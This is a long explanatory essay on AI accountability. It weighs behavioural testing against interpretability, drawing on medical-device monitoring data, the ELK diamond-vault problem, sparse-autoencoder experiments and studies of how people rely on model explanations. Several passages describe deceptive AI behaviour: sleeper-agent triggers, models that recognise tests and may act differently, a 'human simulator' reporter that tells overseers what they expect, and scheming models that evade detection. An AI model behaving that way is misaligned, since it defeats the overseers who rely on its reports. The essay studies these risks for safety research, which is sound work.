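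Even six scores of one would not establish that a page is safe, because the score records that a scan takes place, and the scan may overlook the text file. O'Neill similarly complained that officials in British public services chose performance indicators because they were easy to measure. This gave schools a reason to pick easier examinations and hospitals a reason to concentrate on procedures that shortened their waiting lists. A company could likewise produce a monitoring plan and a complaints procedure mainly to get the marks. As safeguards, Konrad and colleagues propose independent assessors and a public record of any disagreement among them.

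### How well existing regimes meet the conditions

Konrad and colleagues grade five existing regimes as high, medium or low on each condition. Every regime gets at least one low grade, so none would pass if a low grade counted as a zero. For example, American lenders must give rejected applicants specific reasons, but the public usually cannot see whether a credit model is getting worse. New York City requires a bias audit of automated hiring tools, but a rejected candidate may have no meaningful way to challenge the tool's role in the decision.

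In medicine, the low grade is for monitoring. Konrad and colleagues report that only 9.0% of the documents for AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) contained a prospective post-market surveillance study, which follows how a device performs once it is in use. They take the figure from a 2024 review of 692 devices, 62 of which had such a study in their public approval documents. A manufacturer might monitor a device without mentioning it there, so the figure doesn't show that the other 91% go unmonitored. Konrad and colleagues later describe the figure as the share of devices with a "surveillance plan", which goes beyond what the review counted.

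Other evidence suggests that monitoring is weak. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* covers devices cleared up to December 2025. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and only three had been studied for outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

The low rate of reported harm from AI medical devices could mean that the devices are safe or that the reporting is poor. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found adverse-event reports for 5.2% of the devices cleared up to July 2023, and recalls of 5.8%. Both rates were lower than for devices without AI that took the same route to approval. But *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found that much of the information in the FDA's database of adverse-event reports was missing, and much of the rest was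 vague or inaccurate.

Some failures would not produce a report. *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology* gives the example of a hospital that switches to a stronger MRI scanner. A program that reads the images may then become less accurate, but current surveillance concentrates on malfunctions, serious injuries and deaths, so the decline may go unnoticed.

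These findings weaken the comparison with surgeons, which depends on somebody keeping track of results. For medical AI, this often seems not to happen. The findings don't refute the institutional argument, which is about what societies ought to require, and they don't show that opening up the devices' internals would have protected patients any better.

### Failures that a good record can miss

Even careful monitoring reveals little about rare failures. If a model puts a leak in one of every 1,000 payment pages, a tester who examines 3,000 pages at random still has about a 5% chance of finding no leaks (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So 3,000 clean pages are only just enough to rule out that rate with 95% confidence. At that rate, a model that writes a payment page for each of 100,000 shops would expose the customers of about 100 of them. The test results may also lose much of their value when the developer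 releases a new version of the model, since they came from the old one.

Concealed failures are worse because more testing may not reveal them, as with the sleeper agent and its trigger. A model might also behave differently when it recognises a test. Konrad and colleagues cite an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model from Google, had to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. It scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for humans and 0.5 for guessing. This shows that the model could recognise tests, but not that it used this ability to deceive anyone.

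Konrad and colleagues concede that inspecting internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect a deceptive objective, and that inspection is necessary wherever it is the only reliable signal. They argue that it is not enough, partly because a model's internals can represent a hazard that its answers omit. The concession is large because it means that checking results must sometimes be supplemented by inspection, though it leaves intact their claim that inspection cannot replace those checks.

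Fok and Weld also limit their claim to people deciding whether to accept a particular recommendation. They explicitly exclude debugging and auditing, to which they think explanations may be better suited. A developer who finds that a model keeps highlighting spots outside the lung has found a fault that could affect many patients, even though she has not verified any single diagnosis. Their argument counts against giving explanations to the shop owner, but it does not settle whether specialists should inspect the model on her behalf.

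### Judging the judges

A licensing body can protect users only if it can tell good results from bad ones. This is realistic for payment pages, because security specialists know how to attack a page and can recognise a leak. Institutions can then solve the problem of the shop owner's ignorance, and the argument for checking results is most convincing in cases like this.

This argument is less convincing where the experts cannot judge the answers either. Konrad and colleagues say that a verification regime is only as strong as its evaluators, and they want evaluators to measure whether their own accuracy holds up as models become nearly as capable as they are. O'Neill sees no complete answer to the question of who will guard the guardians, since every guarantee is incomplete and people have to trust somebody in the end.

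Where a model's outputs cannot be checked, Konrad and colleagues would not let it act on its own in anything consequential. It could still advise a named person, who would be accountable for the decision. But that person could not check the advice either, and Fok and Weld's theory gives little reason to expect that an explanation would help her catch the model's mistakes. Her customers or patients would know whom to blame for a wrong answer, but they would be no safer from one.

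## The case for reading a model's internals when its answers cannot be judged

Suppose a security specialist trains a model to judge whether payment pages leak customers' data. He labels thousands of pages as safe or leaking and rewards the model for matching his labels. The model could learn to look for leaks, or it could learn to predict what the specialist would say. Both strategies earn full reward as long as his labels are right. They give different answers only on pages whose leaks are too subtle for him to spot, which are the pages he wanted help with. On those pages, a model that looks for leaks would answer "leaking", while one that predicts his labels would answer "safe".

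An overseer who does not know the right answers cannot use another test to find out which strategy the model has learned, because he could not mark it. Supporters of interpretability argue that if no overseer can tell a good model's answers from a bad one's, the overseer has to look at how each model produces them. Konrad and colleagues accept that inspection is necessary where it provides the only reliable signal, so the dispute is about whether anyone can read that signal.

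### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described this problem for the Alignment Research Center in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Latent knowledge here means facts that a model has worked out but its output does not reveal.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI system called the SmartVault that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. Part of the system, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system then chooses actions whose predicted video people would approve of. Many action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might stop a burglar, while another might let him swap the diamond for a fake, and both videos would show what looks like the diamond on its pedestal.

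To predict the second video correctly, the predictor must in some sense have computed that the burglar would make the swap. To access this information, the developers add a second output, the "reporter", which shares the predictor's computations and answers questions in words. They train the reporter on simple scenes, where people can see what happened, and hope its answers will also be truthful for complicated ones.

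Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The "direct translator" puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. The "human simulator" predicts what a person who saw the video would believe, and reports that. The table shows how each would answer "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

| What happens | What a viewer believes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
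|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the burglar | It is there | Yes | Yes |
| The burglar carries the diamond out in full view | It is gone | No | No |
| The burglar leaves a perfect fake | It is there | No | Yes |

The training scenes are all like the first two rows, so both reporters get the same score. Adding scenes like the third would make things worse, because people would label them wrongly and training would reward the simulator for copying their mistake. Asking the reporter whether it is honest does not help either. The Astral Codex Ten post *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that a model predicting what people are likely to believe will answer yes.

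The developers could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible, but they expect a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool any set of sensors, and they don't want to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

A direct translator may also be hard to build. The Alignment Research Center's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. This could be fairly easy for the diamond if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, because the reporter could then search those points for the diamond and check whether it is inside the building. The solution is less clear when a model relies on concepts that people do not have.

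Christiano and colleagues deliberately look for worst cases, rejecting a training method if they can think of one plausible way for it to fail, however unlikely. Their argument therefore gives no estimate of how often real training produces a human simulator. They also find it plausible that a reporter trained on easy scenes would stay honest on hard ones.

### What feedback on answers can guarantee

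Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the argument into a theorem. They first separate truthfulness from honesty. An answer *y* to a question about some fact *Y* is truthful if *Y* = *y*. It is honest if *y* is the value that the model itself considers most probable, given what it has observed:

P_model(*Y* = *y* | observations) ≥ P_model(*Y* = *y′* | observations) for every alternative *y′*.

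A misinformed model can be honest and wrong. But a capable model with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful, so it seems developers could train honesty by rewarding true answers.

Friedl and colleagues prove two results about this hope. In the first, the evaluator makes mistakes during training that follow a learnable pattern, like a specialist who always overlooks one kind of leak. Any model that does as well as possible under such an evaluator in every situation is what they call an "evaluation simulator", the general form of the human simulator. In the second, the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. Training may still produce a simulator, and the feedback cannot rule that out.

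The second result assumes that training does not favour any one of the models that perform equally well. Real training might favour one, for instance because it is simpler, and Christiano and colleagues discuss ways to make training favour the direct translator. So the theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty but does not show that dishonesty is likely. It also assumes that people and the model describe the world with the same variables, so it does not address the problem of translating between them.

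The theorem applies to feedback that depends only on a model's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues offer no solution, but suggest that researchers try using interpretability to provide feedback. Others still hope to make more progress using outputs. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under oversight of varying quality, so that when deployed it can answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging it.

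### Two classifiers with the same outputs

Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher, proposed a simpler version of the problem in 2024 so that people could experiment on it. He replaced the question-answering model with a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. Two classifiers *C*₁ and *C*₂ are "behaviourally identical" on a set of examples if

*C*₁(*x*) = *C*₂(*x*) for every example *x* in the set.

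One of two models does the intended task, and the other does something else that happens to give the same results. A researcher has to work out which will be more accurate on a wider range of inputs. She may examine the activations of both models but may not use any labelled example on which they disagree.

The specialist's problem and the vault problem both have this form. In the specialist's case, one classifier detects leaks and the other detects what he would call a leak. Researchers would ordinarily tell the two classifiers apart by collecting examples on which they differ. Marks rules this out because, for the questions that matter here, nobody could label those examples.

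In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) studied a small case with only one classifier. They wanted to find out from its internals whether it had learned the wrong task, and to correct it if so. To do this, they needed to turn its activations into something a person could read.

### How a sparse autoencoder makes activations readable

A single number in a model's list of activations often responds to several unrelated things, rather than to just one, such as a female name. Researchers who examine the numbers one at a time therefore seldom find a clear meaning.

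A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary:

*x* = *f*₁(*x*)*v*₁ + *f*₂(*x*)*v*₂ + … + *b* + *ε*(*x*)

Here *x* is the list of activations. Each *v* is a feature, which is a fixed pattern of activations, and each *f* measures how strongly that feature is present. The term *b* is a constant, and *ε* is whatever the features don't capture. Training makes *ε* small but also penalises the total strength of the features, so the features are "sparse", meaning that most of them have a strength of zero on any given input.

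In an invented example that leaves out the constant, the list of activations is (1.2, 1.7). If the dictionary contains the pattern (0.6, 0.8), the autoencoder can approximate the list as 2 × (0.6, 0.8), with a leftover of (0, 0.1). It could instead reproduce the list exactly as 1.2 × (1, 0) + 1.7 × (0, 1), but that takes two features with a total strength of 2.9, which the penalty discourages.

Researchers have to name the autoencoder's features themselves. They guess what a feature represents by looking at the texts in which it is strongest and at the words it makes more likely. If the pattern (0.6, 0.8) appears mainly when the text contains "Mary" or "Susan", they might label it "female name".

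Marks and colleagues used dictionaries with 64 times as many features as there were numbers in the list. Even so, the features left 1 to 15% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and nobody can read that part. Researchers also have to train new autoencoders for each model, at considerable cost. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that by mid-2024 the technique worked on models with billions of weights. It also lists some of the technique's problems, for instance that two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points may find different features.

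### A profession classifier that had mostly learned gender

Marks and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a language model with about 70 million weights. Their training set, drawn from a public collection of professional biographies, contained only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier could identify the nurses perfectly by gender alone.

To measure what the classifier had learned, it was tested on a second set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. It identified the profession correctly in 61.9% of cases, but its output matched the person's gender in 87.4%.

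Together, these figures show where it went wrong. For male professors and female nurses, who make up half of the second set, gender and profession lead to the same output. Let *a* be the classifier's accuracy on that half, and *b* its accuracy at identifying professions in the other half. Then

(*a* + *b*)/2 = 0.619 and (*a* + 1 − *b*)/2 = 0.874,

which gives *a* ≈ 0.99 and *b* ≈ 0.25. The classifier was almost perfect on the kinds of people in its training set and wrong about three-quarters of the male nurses and female professors.

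The method for finding and fixing this used no labelled examples from the second set. It had four steps.

1. The researchers estimated how much each feature mattered, by asking how the classifier's error on the original training set would change if they set the feature to zero. Testing every feature separately would have taken too long, so they used an approximation from calculus. This left 67 influential features.
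2. They inspected each one by hand. One feature responded to words such as "nurse" and "nursing", another responded to female names, and a third made words such as "himself" and "beard" more likely. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to a person's profession, most of them because they concerned gender.
3. They switched off those 55 by setting them to zero.
4. They retrained the last layer, the simple classifier itself, on the original biased set.

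The table gives the results on the balanced set. A classifier that ignored gender would match it about 50% of the time. "Worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features switched off, last layer retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
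| Trained on the balanced set, for comparison | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With the gender features turned off, the classifier could train on the biased set without relearning the bias. It was as accurate overall as a classifier trained from the start on data that included male nurses and female professors.

The autoencoder was essential. When Marks and colleagues tried to do the same with single activations, they could interpret almost none of them and gave up. They then broke the task's rules by using the balanced set to choose which 55 activations to switch off, and still reached only 75.5% accuracy on profession. A rival method that restricts the classifier to recognisable concepts reached 83.3%. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) has since repeated the task with a technique that needs fewer features and much less computing time.

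The experiment shows that a person can sometimes detect and correct a wrong strategy that is invisible in the training answers. But the case was easy because the model was tiny, the classifier had only two possible outputs, and a beard is obviously irrelevant to being a professor. The researchers also interpreted the features using a large general collection of text, which presumably includes some male nurses. Marks expects that they could have interpreted the features without it, since a feature that responds to female pronouns is easy to recognise even in biographies of nurses.

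### "True" or "true according to smart humans"

Marks himself raises the main objection. Suppose one classifier sorts statements by whether they are true, and another by whether smart humans think they are true. A researcher examining the second finds a feature that responds to "Paris is the capital of France" and thousands of other true statements, so she labels it "true". But a feature for "true according to smart humans" would respond to the same statements. To tell the two apart, she would need a true statement that smart humans reject, and she cannot recognise one. Marks expects the interpretation step to fail completely here, because working out what the feature represents is as hard as judging the model's answers.

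Some evidence suggests that models represent truth and belief separately. Researchers can train a probe to separate true statements from false ones. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared such a probe with another that picked out false statements people believed in a past era. The two relied on nearly unrelated directions in the model's activations. This result is encouraging, but the researchers could train the second probe only because they now know which of those old beliefs were wrong. Nobody has a list of the mistakes experts are making today. The paper also warns that truth probes may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is.

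Even a perfect reading of a model's internals might reveal only what the model believes. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) suggests that truth probes detect belief, because they predict whether a model will take back an answer better than they predict whether the answer is correct. Detecting belief would be enough in the vault example, where the predictor has worked out that the diamond is gone. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites similar cases in language models, where the activations may encode the right answer while the model gives a wrong one. But it may not help the shop owner if her page leaks because the model learned an outdated habit, since the model may have no latent knowledge of the problem to elicit.

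Marks proposes two ways forward. The first is to interpret a feature by its connections to other features, not only by the texts that activate it. If only "true according to smart humans" draws on features about people and what they can see, its connections might distinguish it from "true". The second is to concentrate on problems where the wrong strategy leaves conspicuous signs. A vault reporter that answers from the video has to depend on features about the camera, even when the question is only about the diamond. Checking whether an answer depends on the camera is much closer to the profession example than checking whether the answer is true.

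### Why some researchers settled for one layer of defence

Many people argue that only interpretability can reliably expose a deceptive model, because a model can easily fake its answers but not its internal computations. Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to believe this. In 2025 he argued against it, saying that critics of behavioural tests were overlooking equally serious problems with their own interpretability tools.

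Autoencoders miss some features, and researchers can misread the ones they find. Without an independent record of what a model is computing, it is hard to know how much of it anyone has understood. Models seem to contain some simple mechanisms, but also many special-purpose rules that cannot be described simply. For Nanda, the hardest problem is proving a negative. A researcher who finds no sign of deception may have overlooked it, and Nanda does not know whether ruling it out would require understanding 90% of the model or 99.99%. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that the tools cannot read them.

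Nanda still wants interpretability as one layer among several imperfect defences. Probes take little compute to run, so a developer could use them to decide which answers deserve a more intensive check. Reading a model's internals can also help show whether it passes a test only because it recognises the test. It can also suggest explanations for strange behaviour, which researchers then check by other means. Nanda presents his pessimism as a forecast about research and admits that large numbers of AI researchers could overturn it.

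Nanda's position became firmer during the year. According to the podcaster Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of the field is probably dead and sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI models are thinking. In December, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that his team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team now works on specific safety problems and measures progress on test tasks. Google DeepMind recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning, and developing new ones only when those fail. In a talk at the time, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), Nanda cited work at Anthropic on whether a Claude model recognises when it is being tested, in which adding a chosen pattern to the model's activations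 was more effective than complicated techniques.

Some researchers still aim to understand models completely. In response to this debate, the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* presents a set of very small models, with between 8 and 1,408 weights, as test cases for that goal. The centre describes them as challenging despite their size. Pythia-70M, the small model in the profession experiment, has about 50,000 times as many weights as the largest AlgZoo model.

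Barez and colleagues take a position close to Nanda's. They think behavioural safety measures are not robust against sophisticated failures such as deception, but are unsure whether current methods for reading internals are adequate either. They treat these methods as one approach among many, and warn that partial understanding can create false confidence.

Persuading other people with evidence about a model's internals is also difficult. *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that such evidence has to rest at least partly on behaviour. A reading that looks sinister could suffice if it also predicts what the model does. But a company probably would not withdraw a profitable model just because someone reported that feature 29,295 was active, and the finding does not protect the shop owner if nobody acts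 on it.

### What a second imperfect check adds

Suppose that behavioural tests miss 30% of bad models and readings of internals miss 60%. These numbers are invented, and so are the others below. The readings are clearly the worse check, but a developer who already runs the tests only needs to know whether the readings catch bad models that the tests miss. The share of bad models that escape both checks is

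P(tests miss) × P(readings miss, given that the tests missed).

Suppose tests miss 30% of bad models and readings of the models' internals miss 60%. If the errors are independent, both checks miss 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 of the bad models, so adding the readings reduces the misses from 30% to 18%. If the readings miss every model that the tests miss, the misses stay at 30% and the readings add nothing. In the best case, the 40% of bad models that the readings catch include all of the 30% that the tests miss, and none escape. All three outcomes are possible when the readings miss 60% overall, so we cannot tell from that rate alone whether the readings are worth having.

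Reading a model's activations may catch some failures that judging its answers misses. Developers train models to produce answers that people like, which puts much more pressure on the answers than on the activations. A model could therefore learn to look good without learning to hide how it works. This advantage would shrink if developers started to train models against the activation readings. Both methods may also miss the same failures. If a harmful behaviour depends on a trigger that never appears in the tests, the internal features behind it may stay inactive, in which case reading the activations during those tests would not reveal it.

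False alarms matter as well. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* treats detecting models that secretly scheme against their developers as a classification problem in which the developer can err by releasing a schemer or by holding back a harmless model.

Imagine 10,000 models, of which 1%, or 100, are bad. Readings that miss 60% of the bad ones flag 40 of them. If they also wrongly flag 10% of the 9,900 good models, that adds 990 false alarms. The share of flagged models that are bad is

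40 / (40 + 990) ≈ 0.04.

A developer who withdrew every flagged model would therefore be wrong about 96% of the time. The flag is still useful for deciding which models to investigate, because a flagged model is about four times as likely to be bad as one chosen at random. The absence of a flag is much less informative. Of the 8,970 unflagged models, 60 are bad, so not being flagged lowers the risk only from 1% to about 0.67%.

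The developer also has to decide how to combine the checks. Suppose the behavioural tests wrongly flag 5% of good models and all errors are independent.

| Rule | Bad models caught, out of 100 | Good models flagged, out of 9,900 | Share of flagged models that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act if either check raises a flag | 82 | about 1,436 | 5% |
| Act only if both do | 28 | about 50 | 36% |

Only the first rule reduces misses from 30% to 18%, and it also raises the most false alarms. Those false alarms are acceptable if a flag leads to a closer look, but harmful if it leads to a ban.

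Reading a model's internals can sometimes lead to evidence that anyone can check. Suppose a researcher notices that a model activates a feature for one country before writing a payment page. She asks the model for payment pages for shops in that country and finds that they save card numbers in a text file. A shop owner, who can open the file in her browser, does not have to trust the researcher's interpretation of the feature. When nobody can answer a question independently, the researcher has only a feature that might mean "true" or just "true according to smart humans", with no evidence like the file to settle which.

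## Do people catch more errors when they are shown how a model works?

Seeing how a model produced her payment page might not help the shop owner notice where it went wrong. Researchers tested this with a model so simple that anyone can follow its arithmetic. People who saw the arithmetic were better at predicting the model's answers than people who saw only the answers, but worse at correcting one of its large mistakes.

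In such experiments, "explanation" can mean an account of how the model reached its answer, such as the formula it used, or an argument for the answer, such as the paragraph a chatbot writes after "yes". Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that an argument can be persuasive without accurately describing the model's computation. Results for one kind of explanation are therefore weak evidence about the other.

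### Four experiments with apartment prices

The most thorough evidence on showing people a model's workings comes from Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people from an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a model. Some saw only the model's predictions. Others also saw its formula:

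predicted price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Both groups saw the same predictions, so any difference in their estimates came from how the model was presented. Other groups used a version of the model with eight features instead of two, again with or without the formula. In the first two experiments, another group had no model.

In the first experiment, each participant practised on ten apartments and then priced twelve new ones. For each new apartment, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. The last apartment was an invented one with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula prices it at

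3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000.

This price estimate is far too high because the model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, no matter how few bedrooms there are. Anyone who could see the formula had the information needed to spot the problem.

People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. On ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature version. They would have done better to follow it, since the model was more accurate than their adjusted estimates. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who did not.

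Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues do not report effect sizes for this last result, so the table gives Cohen's *d* estimated from their test statistics. Cohen's *d* is the difference between the group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. It is approximately 2*t*/√df, where *t* is the test statistic and df is the degrees of freedom, a number slightly below the number of people compared.

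| Experiment | People | Set-up | How much less people corrected the model when they saw its formula (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | 0.19 |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to US levels | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimates before seeing the model | about 0, not significant |
| 4, no warning | 397 | No guessing of the model's prediction | 0.37 |
| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual layout | about 0, not significant |

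These effects are modest. A *d* of 0.34 means that if we pick one person at random from each group, the person who did not see the formula will have corrected the model more about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the formula made no difference. In the first experiment, the groups differed by roughly $37,000 on a prediction of $1.5 million.

The effect was also less clear for a milder case. The eleventh apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1.19 million. The preregistered measure was the distance between a person's estimate and the model's prediction, and seeing the formula made no significant difference to it in any of the three experiments that used this apartment. An unplanned analysis of the first two experiments did find larger pricing errors among people who saw a formula. People without a model priced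 this apartment most accurately, although having a model improved estimates for ordinary apartments.

### Why the formula got in the way

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations. The first was information overload, since people busy with the formula may have paid less attention to the strange apartment. The second was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. People who knew the formula could accurately guess the model's inflated prediction, and that guess was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate. People without the formula underestimated the prediction, apparently because they assumed the model would adjust for the odd layout.

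In the third experiment, participants priced all twelve apartments before they heard about the model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. To measure how far they moved, the researchers used the "weight of advice":

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has given the prediction a weight of 0.5. People did not give significantly more weight to the simple model with a visible formula than to the eight-feature model without one. Seeing a formula also no longer made them worse at correcting the unusual apartments. This result fits both explanations, because participants had already studied each apartment without distraction and had their own first estimate in front of them.

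The fourth experiment removed the step in which people guessed the model's prediction. Seeing the formula still reduced corrections, so anchoring on that guess cannot be the whole explanation. Half of the participants also saw a message in red saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asking them to take this into account. With the message, the formula no longer reduced corrections for the original three-bathroom apartment. For an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the formula's effect fell from *d* = 0.35 to 0.17. The remaining difference was not statistically significant, though that does not prove it was zero.

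Overload is a reasonable explanation, though the researchers did not measure attention directly. The message not only helped people notice the layout but also told them to use it. The researchers could write the message only because they already knew which apartments were unusual. They suggest training a second model to detect such cases, asking people for their own estimate first, or hiding the formula until someone requests it. Making an estimate first would not help the shop owner, who does not know what a secure payment page looks like.

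The formula distracted laypeople, but it helped the researchers, who were specialists, find the model's weakness. They could see from it that the model overvalued extra bathrooms, and they designed the unusual apartments to exploit this.

All four experiments used one kind of model and one task. A formula with three numbers is much easier to read than a language model with billions of weights, so the experiments tested transparency under favourable conditions. However, a useful one-sentence summary of a language model's internals might help people catch more errors than a formula does.

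### What happens when a chatbot argues for its answer

Chatbots usually give users an argument for an answer instead of a formula. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of such arguments on 308 American adults. Participants answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot, whose responses the researchers had prepared using ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each participant, the chatbot was right four times and wrong four times. Each answer came alone, with an argument, with three clickable sources, or with both.

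The last column of the table is the average of participants' accuracy on questions the chatbot got right and their accuracy on questions it got wrong.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| An argument | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
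| An argument and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly. This probably explains why people who were shown only an answer agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right. The differences between the rows are more informative than the percentages.

Arguments made people agree more often with both right and wrong answers. Average accuracy still rose because the gain on right answers was larger than the loss on wrong ones. If the same percentages held for a model that is right 95% of the time, adding arguments would lead people to accept about 105 more right answers and two more wrong ones per 1,000 answers. That may be worthwhile for trivia questions, but less so for payment pages, where each extra error could expose a shop's customers to theft.

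Showing people sources reduced their reliance on wrong answers by ten percentage points and increased their agreement with right ones. But when the sources came with an argument, people accepted 76.9% of wrong answers, almost as many as when they saw the answer alone.

Kim and colleagues found that 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source, and only 45 clicked in all four tasks that offered them. When the chatbot was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not click. People who clicked also took about twice as long over each question. Clicking may not have caused the whole difference in accuracy, since people who click may be more careful anyway. The sources in the experiment were real and relevant, whereas a chatbot may cite sources that don't exist or don't support its claims. Participants wrote that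 the mere presence of sources made answers more credible, so links can reassure people even when unopened.

In three of the twelve arguments for wrong answers, the chatbot contradicted itself. For example, it claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, make the share just under half. People agreed with 69.7% of these answers, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers whose arguments were consistent. The researchers had not assigned the contradictions at random, so something else about those three questions may have contributed. A reader can catch the mistake about Brazil with simple arithmetic, but an argument for the safety of a payment page would rarely contain an error that the shop owner could recognise.

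Written explanations may also discourage people from checking. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren (2026) asked non-experts to judge claims with the help of an AI fact-checker. Participants relied on the evidence whatever else they saw, but looked at it less often when the system also provided a written explanation.

### Doubting a model without correcting it

A user may trust a model less and still accept its mistakes. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) gave 26 researchers a tool that matches each claim in a model's answer to evidence in scientific papers and marks the claims that lack support. The participants trusted the model less with this tool than with ordinary citations, but they relied on its text just as much when they edited it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute this to the effort proper editing would have taken. The participants were experts, so lack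 of skill was not the main obstacle.

Users might also look for mistakes in a model's written reasoning. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether people notice them by altering a model's reasoning about 400 moral scenarios to remove steps, insert contradictions or add invented details. Readers often missed the flaws when they agreed with the verdict. Omissions were the most common flaw in real reasoning, and neither people nor models caught them reliably. This is discouraging for the shop owner, because a model's reasoning about her page might omit where the card numbers go.

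Users may not see a model's reasoning. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) notes that mainstream products often hide it, and that ordinary users have no established way to inspect it.

### The tally of 29 results

Fok and Weld theorize that explanations help people make decisions only if the explanations make answers easier to check. They compiled a table of 29 results from earlier studies and recorded, for each one, whether the explanation allowed such a check and whether people and the model together did better than either alone.

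| Did the explanation allow a check? | Results | Did people and the model together beat either alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | Yes, in all 5 |
| No | 21 | No, in all 21 |
| No | 3 | Yes, but they also did so without the explanation |

The five successes involved mazes, trivia, questions about Wikipedia articles and two sets of multiple-choice questions. The apartment experiments are among the 21 failures.

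If the five successes were distributed at random among the 29 results, the chance of all five being in the group that allowed a check would be one in 118,755. But this calculation is weak evidence if Fok and Weld's knowledge of the results influenced how they classified the explanations. They don't describe how they classified them or mention any raters who were unaware of the results.

They could have classified some studies differently. They say that written arguments let people check the answers in one study of multiple-choice questions about long texts, but not in another. This distinction may be justified, because people in the successful study could interact with the model. But a rater who did not know the results might have put both studies in the same group.

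The pattern would still hold if a few results were reclassified. If an independent rater decided that three of the failures had allowed a check, the group that allowed one would have five successes in eight results, and none of the other 21 results would show a benefit that depended on the explanation.

The type of task is harder to separate from the type of explanation. All five successes involved questions with a definite answer that someone could find in a text or trace on a page. Many of the failures involved predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, which even a perfect explanation cannot settle. These results therefore support the idea that people do better when they can check an answer, but they do not show that a better explanation would make an uncheckable answer checkable.

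### When arguments did help

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the other side. The researchers gave 80 science and engineering students ten questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, together with ChatGPT-5's answers. They chose the questions so that six of the answers were right and four were wrong. Each row of the table describes a separate group of 20 students.

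| What students saw with the model's answer | Right answers they followed | Wrong answers they corrected | Students' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
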